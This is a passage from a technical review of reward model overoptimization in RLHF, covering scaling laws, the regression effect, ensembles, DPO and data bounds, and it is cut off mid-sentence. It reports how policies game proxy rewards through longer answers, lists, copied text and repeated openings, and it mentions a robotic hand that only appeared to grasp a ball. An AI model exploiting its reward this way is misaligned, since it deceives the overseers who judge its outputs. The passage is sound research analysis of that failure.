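The researchers rescaled the scores after the optimization runs, so this changed only the reported scores. Rescaling cannot affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. For reinforcement learning, they thought it probably made no difference either, because their training algorithm is insensitive to the scale of the loss. Most of their runs also had no KL penalty that inflated rewards could outweigh.

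### Why calibration can fail under selection

ECE is an average over the answers in a test set, so it can hide large errors on rare answers that optimization selects. Suppose a reward model is well calibrated on the starting policy's typical answers but overrates the top-scoring 0.1% by 50 percentage points. Those answers add only 0.0005 to the ECE, but best-of-n with 1,000 draws will pick one of them 63% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the general problem that the reward estimate is accurate on typical samples, but the selected samples become less typical as n grows.

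Reinforcement learning can go further, because it makes answers common that the starting policy almost never wrote. Most answers scoring 3 might have been clear and correct before optimization but merely long afterward, so the same score would no longer imply the same chance that people will like the answer. Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy does not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs is an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, meaning it need not converge on the right parameters even with unlimited data. The paper proposes retraining the reward model periodically on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output.

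Bai and colleagues saw calibration break down in practice. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of the two. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model the policy was optimized against gave clearly higher scores than the other. The gap understates the problem, since errors that both reward models share don't show up in it. In separate tests, Elo scores from crowdworkers did not match the reward models' predictions.

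They blamed a lack of training data at high scores and began collecting fresh comparisons from their latest policies about once a week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with some of these newer comparisons.

Calibration doesn't always fail during optimization, though. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured it on the policy's own samples during training. Their judge, with about 26 billion parameters, estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They fitted its Platt scaling on 1,024 answers from four other models, froze the scaling, and used the judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. Over 25,600 samples, the judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same network but ordinary next-token probabilities. The average reward stayed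 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy was not inflating its score.

When training used only problems that the policy mostly failed, the same judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted held steady at 9–10%, so there was no sign of exploitation. The judge's calibration had come from a set of answers with a different mix of difficulty. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies judges across tasks, likewise treats this kind of miscalibration as a failure that can occur without optimization pressure.

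I would not generalize from the successful run. It was short and used a single random seed, and the developers were testing their own judge, which was about 15 times the size of the policy. Mathematical answers are also right or wrong, unlike most preferences.

Another approach is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty about each answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a model to predict a range of rewards for each answer and uses the width of the range to stabilize reinforcement learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the reward of unusual answers before best-of-n picks a winner. Both methods depend on the uncertainty estimate staying reliable where the reward does not. *RewardUQ* compares several such estimates on a fixed benchmark but does not optimize a policy against any of them, so it does not show whether this holds during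 optimization.

### The regression effect

Selection also favours lucky errors, even when the answers all come from the starting policy. The simplest model of this has a proxy reward equal to the gold reward plus noise:

proxy = gold + noise

Gold and noise are independent and normally distributed, and both average zero over the starting policy's answers. If an answer has proxy score p, how high is its gold score g likely to be? The noise must have been p − g. Under the normal distribution, the most likely g is the one that minimizes

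g² / Var(gold) + (p − g)² / Var(noise)

Setting the derivative to zero gives g / Var(gold) = (p − g) / Var(noise), and therefore

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

The most likely value is also the average here, because the distribution of g for a given p is itself normal. With variances of 1 and 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.5, or two thirds, so a proxy gain of 3 yields a gold gain of 2. The missing 1 was noise. Best-of-n looks only at the proxy score, so the same fraction applies to whichever answer it selects:

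| n | Expected proxy gain | Expected gold gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 |

The fraction is the square of the correlation between proxy and gold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a formula for this correlation in terms of the noise-to-signal ratio. The correlation can also be calculated from accuracy. In this model, a proxy that ranks 70% of random pairs in the same order as the gold reward keeps 35% of its apparent gain, one at 80% keeps 65%, and one at 90% keeps 90%. More accurate reward models therefore lose less of their apparent gain.

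Multiplying every proxy score by two thirds would make the predicted gains right on average, at any n. It would not improve the selected answers, because the scaling keeps all the answers in the same order.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of correction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four candidates, which the researchers scored on a small set of test questions and again on 600 held-out ones. The small test set is the proxy, and it is noisy because it has few questions. With 16 questions, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. Shrinking the measured advantages by an estimated fraction brought their average within 0.6 points of the held-out figure, compared with an error of 5 points without the correction. The normal-distribution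 formula predicted the fraction fairly well, but was too optimistic where the candidates' true effects had heavy tails.

The fraction of the proxy gain that carries over to the gold reward stays above zero however large the noise is. With a noise variance 100 times the gold variance, a proxy gain of 3 yields a gold gain of 0.03. Regression to the mean therefore cannot make the gold reward fall, though it can make optimization nearly useless.

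Dropping the assumption of independence changes less than one might expect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let gold and noise have a covariance c and find that, far out in the tail, the fraction becomes

(Var(gold) + c) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise) + 2c)

This is negative if c is below −Var(gold), which requires the noise to vary more than the gold reward. If the gold variance is 1, the noise variance is 4 and c = −1.5, a proxy gain of 3 comes with a gold loss of 0.75. But the proxy is then negatively correlated with gold even before optimization. As long as everything is normally distributed, the expected gold reward is a straight line in the proxy score, so it can't first rise and then fall.

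The gold reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues did rise and then fall. They concluded that either the noise violated the assumptions or there was another cause, and thought the main cause was that the policy had moved away from the answers the proxy had learned from. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and a policy can then keep adding words long after they stop helping.

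## How reward-model size changes overoptimization

Gao and colleagues found that a formula with two coefficients describes how the gold reward rises and falls during optimization, and that the coefficients change smoothly with the size of the reward model. Several later experiments use the same design.

The size sweep varied only the size of the proxy, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Every policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and every proxy learned from the same 90,000 comparisons. The researchers optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance and they did not fit the trend.

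"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives an example of best-of-n on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores follow smooth curves when averaged over many prompts, even though they are this erratic on individual ones.

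### Two laws and their peaks

The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For small changes to the policy, reward grows in proportion to the change, while KL grows with its square. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often. Shifting it to 60–40 in favor of the good answer gives a KL of 0.020 nats, and shifting it to 70–30 gives 0.082, so the second shift gains twice as much reward for about four times the KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that if gold rewards are normally distributed, no policy can gain more than √2·d standard deviations.

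For best-of-n, Gao's team found

gold reward = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. A larger α makes this reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. Both coefficients differ by method and reward model.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. Such advance predictions are rare for scaling laws, but this extrapolation was fairly short, because 60 times as many draws increase d by only 30%.

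The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The researchers checked it by fitting the early part of each curve and predicting the rest, but they already had the data when they chose the formula. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it is wrong near the starting policy. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope but gives much worse predictions at large distances.

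Each formula implies a peak, at the point where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β)

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βd*

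The table uses invented coefficients to show what happens when β halves.

| Method | α | β | d at peak | KL at peak (nats) | Gold reward at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.06 | 5 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 55 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.10 | 148 | 22,000 | 14.8 |

For best-of-n, halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 draws with the larger β and about 200 billion with the smaller one, which is too many to be practical. It is more realistic to compare the two reward models at the same number of draws. At n = 60,000, the reward model with the larger β gives a gold reward of 0.70, already past its peak, and the other gives 1.30.

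For reinforcement learning, the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If the true β were 0.18 instead of 0.20, the KL at the peak would nearly double, from 55 to 106 nats, so small errors in the fit cause large errors in any forecast of when to stop. The last row isn't credible, because it puts the policy's average gold score almost 15 standard deviations above its starting point, and the law would probably fail before a policy got that far.

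### What a larger reward model changes

For best-of-n, both coefficients change roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, α is nearly the same at every size, while β falls as the reward model grows. With a larger reward model, the policy can therefore move further from its starting point before the gold reward peaks, and the peak is higher. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak for a given size.

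The linear decline in β cannot continue forever, because β would reach zero at some finite size, and beyond that size the law would predict that the gold reward rises without limit. The sweep ended at 3 billion parameters and does not show where the line starts to bend.

The researchers suggest that α and β reflect two different failures. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, with a slope steeper than the gold reward's initial slope. They interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the regression effect, the part of the proxy gain that was only noise. They attribute β mostly to the proxy's failure outside its training distribution. The fall in β with size would then mean larger reward models extrapolate better.

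This is plausible for β but, I think, less convincing for α in reinforcement learning. In the normal-distribution model of the regression effect, the gold gain at a given KL is proportional to the correlation between proxy and gold. A larger and more accurate reward model should therefore have a larger α, yet α barely changed over a thousandfold range of sizes. One possible reason is that α in the reinforcement-learning formula is the gold reward at d = 1 (since ln 1 = 0), not a slope, and d = 1 is close to the region where the formula is least reliable.

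The paper also warns against extrapolating its laws to more capable policies. The policies it studied were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the laws may not hold for policies that can.

### Why KL cannot compare optimizers

The two laws have different shapes partly because KL grows at different rates under the two methods. It grows with the logarithm of the number of draws in best-of-n, and roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

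Some of a policy's KL divergence from its starting point has nothing to do with quality. Suppose a policy chooses equally among four equally good opening phrases, and training makes it always use the same one. This adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding very little KL. A limit of 10 nats can therefore be strict for one algorithm and loose for another.

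The two methods look much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores but reaches a higher gold peak.

A KL penalty raised the proxy reward that a policy could reach at a given KL but brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so its effect was like stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings.

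### Several rounds of fresh data

A developer can also stop before the peak, collect new comparisons from the current policy, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate what this gains. If k rounds split the total distance d equally, each covers d/k and earns

(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k))

Adding up the k rounds gives

gold reward = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Splitting a distance d into k equal rounds increases the reward by βd ln k over a single round. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a single round reaches its peak reward of 1.5 at d = 7.4. Splitting the same distance into four rounds adds 2.0. The gain depends on β but not α, so fresh data doesn't change the effects that α captures, such as the regression effect.

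The derivation assumes that distances add up across rounds, which is reasonable if d grows steadily with training steps, and that α and β stay the same in every round. The formula must fail when the rounds become very short, because the law does not hold near the starting point.

The assumption of constant coefficients is the weaker of the two. It implies that if each round went to its own peak, k rounds would raise the gold reward k times as much as one, and a hundred rounds would raise it by almost 150 standard deviations. But judging gets harder as the answers improve. In 2022, Bai and colleagues retrained on fresh comparisons and tested their final reward model on answers from three stages of the project. It was 74% accurate on answers from the initial model, 70% on answers selected by best-of-n, and 67% on answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. A reward model in a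 later round therefore must judge harder answers than the first one did, and its β could well be larger.

### When policy and reward model grow together

The size sweep kept the policy fixed, but developers usually scale up both. Bai and colleagues ran a split-half experiment, with one reward model to guide training and a second to check it. They trained policies at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, once against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. The larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model. The data may partly explain this, since almost all the comparisons were between answers from 52-billion-parameter models, and the small policies wrote quite different answers.

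Direct alignment methods tie the two sizes together completely, because they have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

P_start(answer) · e^(r/λ)

Solving this for the reward gives

r = λ ln[ P_new(answer) / P_start(answer) ] + a constant for the prompt

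The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy's probabilities then act as an implicit reward model. If λ is 0.1, and training has made answer A ten times as probable and answer B half as probable, the reward difference is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30, and the implicit reward model gives A a 57% chance of being preferred.

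Overoptimization can occur even without a separate proxy reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths each. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of using a gold reward.

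With all three methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as KL increased. Policies trained with weak penalties often reached their highest win rate only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. At the same penalty strength, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than larger models and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and, with IPO, showed little or none.

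Answer length explained part of the difference. It predicted the implicit reward much better in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. But correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate overoptimization, so the policies also exploited other features.

The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports a rise and fall in win rate as √KL grows, but doesn't favor either formula. At these sizes, growing the reward model and policy together reduced overoptimization. Because both are the same network, the experiment can't separate the effect of a better reward model from that of a better policy.

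Rafailov and colleagues also explain how a policy can go wrong even without a separate reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which are equally likely at the start. The dataset compares only A and B, and each wins once. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probabilities. A policy that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does one that gives them 0.1% each and C 99.8%, although nobody has judged C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so there are many such solutions. In a small simulated environment, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

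### Several reward models instead of a larger one

A larger reward model requires a larger pretrained network, which may not exist or may cost too much. An ensemble instead combines the scores of several reward models of the same size, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained network. The models differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

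- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores

When reward models' scores are only averaged, one faulty model can decide which answer wins. Suppose four of five models score an answer at 1 and the fifth wrongly scores it at 6, while all five score another answer at 1.5. The mean favors the first answer, 2 to 1.5, but using the lowest score favors the second, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also favors the second answer, because the first answer's variance of 4 cuts its score to 0, while the second answer has no variance and stays at 1.5.

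The experiments followed Gao's design with open models: a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles achieved a higher final gold reward than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 draws, but averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

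With PPO, the cautious methods alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

The benefit of ensembles did not shrink as the reward models grew. With best-of-n and noisy labels, answers chosen by an ensemble with a variance penalty beat answers chosen by single reward models 61% of the time at 7 million parameters and 74% at 1.3 billion. Coste and colleagues conclude that the gains from ensembles add to the gains from size. Their single-model runs also reproduced the earlier trends with reward-model size and data, but the best-of-n runs used noisy labels because overoptimization was hard to see without them.

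Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preference data from human annotators in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network make the same mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), with only the random seed differing between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size.

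On ordinary test data for the two preference tasks, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But at every size, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. When one model selected an answer, models from the same pretraining run rated it higher than models from other runs did. This gap did not disappear in the larger models.

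Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single pretraining run. On summaries judged by a larger T5 reward model, best-of-n with 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the starting policy in 90% of comparisons with the first kind of ensemble, 87.3% with the second, and 85.3% with a single model. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score often fell for single models while the proxy reward kept rising. For ensembles from different pretraining runs, the judge's score fell only with the smallest networks.

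Even these ensembles had weaknesses that all their members shared. When the researchers trained a policy to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, though lists made up about 8% of the training data. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied much more from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members of an ensemble disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same way far from the data, which is where optimization pushes the policy.

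They also evaluated the results with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, and measured more overoptimization than with the T5 judge. A gold model trained on the same data as the proxy can therefore understate overoptimization.

Most later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three final layers on one shared network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold reward rose and then fell under ordinary PPO, while the shared network reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other variants, such as averaging the weights of several reward models or training small add-on modules for one network. Variants that start from a single pretrained network use fewer resources but lose the diversity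 that mattered most in the T5 experiments.

### Newer models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeats the size comparison with current methods on a creative writing task. Its reward models are judges built on Qwen3 networks of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on votes on Reddit stories, labeled the comparisons used to train the smaller judges. During policy training, the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and DPO updates the policy.

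Larger judges again produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Each rating is the average for a run's five best checkpoints, on an Elo scale fitted to the gold judge's verdicts.

| Judge size | Judge answers directly | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | below 1437 |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

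Across 16 combinations of judge and policy, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for judges that answer directly, enough to win about 69% of comparisons, and 116 points for judges that reason first. A simple formula based on judge size, policy size and judge type explains 95% of the variation, but that figure covers only the runs used to fit it. The results are less regular than the formula suggests, since the largest reasoning judge did worse than the one with 8 billion parameters.

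This confirms the direction of the size effect but doesn't test the laws. The surviving KL values had been smoothed, and the researchers chose not to fit a curve to them. In a sweep over the strength of the DPO penalty, weaker penalties generally gave higher gold ratings. The rating reached about 378 with the strongest penalty and at least 1122 with the weakest, so the sweep doesn't show where a weaker penalty would start to do harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 draws, but it fits the effect of data, not reward-model size.

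The gold judge and the smaller judges also share a model family, and the smaller ones were trained on the gold judge's labels. Raychev and colleagues looked at the stories from the best checkpoint of a run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered directly. The gold judge rated the policy highly, but 94% of the stories began with the same line.

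## How much optimization a set of preference data can support

A developer can collect more comparisons instead of using a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, and for best-of-n they tested every combination of data quantity and reward-model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them barely helped. Beyond that point, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, and larger models generally improved faster. Larger models did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, but the researchers warn that this result contradicts other internal OpenAI findings and may be an artifact.

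The threshold does not seem to come from too few training steps. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693) and did not change the gold reward. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better gold reward.

They also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of model size or amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. But they found no formula for the effect of data. The coefficients α and β change smoothly with reward-model size but show no clear trend with the number of comparisons. Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with a 44-million-parameter open model, but they didn't provide a formula either.

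### A bound in comparisons and nats

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose a formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

They derive it from a simplified model of the problem:

- There is a large pool of possible responses. Their gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
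- Each prompt makes some of these responses admissible, meaning that they are candidate answers to it. Any given response is admissible with probability p, independently of the rest.
- The dataset consists of M pairs of responses and a label for each pair. Whoever picks the pairs has no information about the rewards or about which responses will be admissible.
- The starting policy chooses without any information about rewards, so it averages μ. The optimized policy can use the labels.

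The gain is the optimized policy's average gold reward minus μ. No policy can exceed

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, it uses a standard inequality that holds for any quantity f:

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + ln(average of e^f under the starting policy)

Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The starting policy picks without regard to reward, so the reward of its answer is an ordinary normal draw, and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

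gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, so the tightest version is the one that counts. It comes from t = √(2K)/σ and gives σ√(2K).

A dataset of M preference pairs contains at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at μ and choosing it gains nothing on average. A policy therefore cannot do better than picking the best admissible response in the dataset, which contains at most 2pM admissible responses on average.

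Let Z be the amount by which the best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean, or zero if no response in the dataset is both admissible and better than average. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − μ)) over all such responses, because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term. The average of that total is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives the same expression as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof.

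The data half of the argument doesn't use the labels, so it would hold even if the dataset recorded every response's exact gold reward. Comparisons might therefore support much less optimization than the bound allows. The paper shows that they support a similar amount by constructing a dataset that compares every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, that covers 774 responses. If p is 1, the best of them is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the upper bound is 5.2. For large datasets with p fixed, the upper bound is about √2 times what the construction achieves. With noisy labels, the construction ranks responses by their share of wins, and the resulting loss approaches zero as M grows.

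### What the bound allows

Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 roughly doubles ln M, from 6.4 to 12.6. So 500 times as much data raises √ln M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend that the KL budget grow in step with ln(pM), where p stands for how much the answers to different prompts have in common. Ten times as much data then supports another 2.3 nats (ln 10), which for best-of-n means ten times as many draws. Under the constructed dataset's more cautious limit, ln(p√(2M)), the increase is only 1.15 nats. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the cautious limit is 6.7 nats and the other is 13.3, or about 2,100 and 1.6 million draws. Nobody knows p for real data, so the law is a guide to how fast a budget should grow but not to how large it should be.

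The theorem rules out further gain beyond the data limit, but it does not imply that the reward must fall. In the paper's construction, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the labels, so the average proxy gain equals the average gold gain. Loosening the KL limit only adds options, so it can never make the best policy worse. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model that is systematically wrong about some answers, which the theorem does not cover.

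### The experiment

To test the effect of dataset size, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models built on Qwen3 networks with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 non-overlapping pairs per prompt. The researchers made the datasets larger by adding prompts, so the smallest, with 600 comparisons, covers two prompts and the largest, with 300,000, covers all 1,000.

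The proxies then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each dataset size, the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192, and fitted these maxima with a + b·f(M) for four choices of f. They also tried exponential tilting, which weights the sampled responses by e^(r/λ). This approximates the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, from which DPO is derived. The table gives R² for some of the fits.

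| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the choice between √log M and log M is much less certain. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy the experiment doesn't distinguish them, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, a paired test favors √log M. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where a straight line in log M accounts for about 99.8% of the variation in √log M. The free constant a makes them even harder to separate. It also means the fits test only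 the curve's shape, not the stronger claim that the gain is proportional to √log M.

Each weight update used 600 comparisons, so the reward model got one update from the smallest dataset and 500 from the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training. Gao and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their own experiment by repeating the data.

The other complication is that the test prompts were new, so none of the test responses appeared in the training pairs. Taken literally, the theorem would allow no gain on them. To apply it, we have to treat a "response" as a kind of answer that recurs across prompts, with p describing how often it recurs. The theorem therefore suggests the shape of the curve, but it doesn't explain how a neural network generalizes from one prompt to another, and the whole measured gain came from that generalization.

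Whether the gold scores are normally distributed matters less. For the four prompts examined, the scores were negatively skewed (between −0.75 and −0.22), and the fits were still good.

### Choosing the pairs during training

The theorem assumes that all the pairs are picked in advance. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, picked them during training. Their policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, answered 64 prompts at a time. A much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, stood in for the human rater. After each batch, they updated the policy and the reward model they were training, and they used an estimate of that reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare next.

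With fewer than 20,000 labels, this policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance from the starting policy. Extrapolating the curves, the team expects a million labels to be as effective as a billion collected in advance.

The projected thousandfold saving in data is compatible with logarithmic growth, because when reward grows that slowly, even a small increase takes far more data. In the simplified model, if labels are exact and each comparison can depend on earlier results, sorting 20,000 responses takes fewer than 300,000 comparisons, and the best response is 4.0 standard deviations above the mean. An all-pairs design can rank only 774 responses with 300,000 comparisons, and the best of those is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. To raise that gain by about a quarter and match sorting, the all-pairs design would have to compare every pair among the 20,000 responses,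 which takes 200 million comparisons, nearly 700 times as many. The thousandfold saving may likewise correspond to a fairly modest improvement in the policy.

Asghari and colleagues also found that earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, so part of their method's advantage comes from more stable training rather than from better-chosen pairs.

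### Trained policies and human labels

Neither best-of-n nor tilting trains a policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how fresh preference data affects a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they had a 7-billion-parameter gold model compare the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and trained a new proxy.

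Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or sampling to keep the dataset the same size. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. These diminishing returns are consistent with a logarithmic law, since √ln M rises by 4.9% between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons but by only 1.8% between 3,000 and 4,000. But the experiment can't confirm the law, because each round both adds comparisons and brings the training data closer to the policy's current answers.

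All these experiments use labels from a model instead of people, but random human error is probably not the main thing this leaves out. In the noisy version of the 70-billion-parameter experiment, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold ranking, and the reward still rose with data in much the same way as it did without the noise. Two annotators with that error rate would agree on 55% to 66% of pairs, less than the 73% agreement among researchers on the summarization project.

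Errors that labelers share are more serious. Gao and colleagues point out that a labeler may choose an answer that only appears to match what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A synthetic experiment can't detect this kind of overoptimization because its gold reward is correct by definition.

### When errors have heavy tails

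A KL budget is useful only if staying close to the starting policy limits the damage that errors in the reward can do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it sometimes doesn't. In its model, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, without any gain in true reward.

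Suppose an error above t has probability 1/t³ under the starting policy. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 10 or more. The cost is

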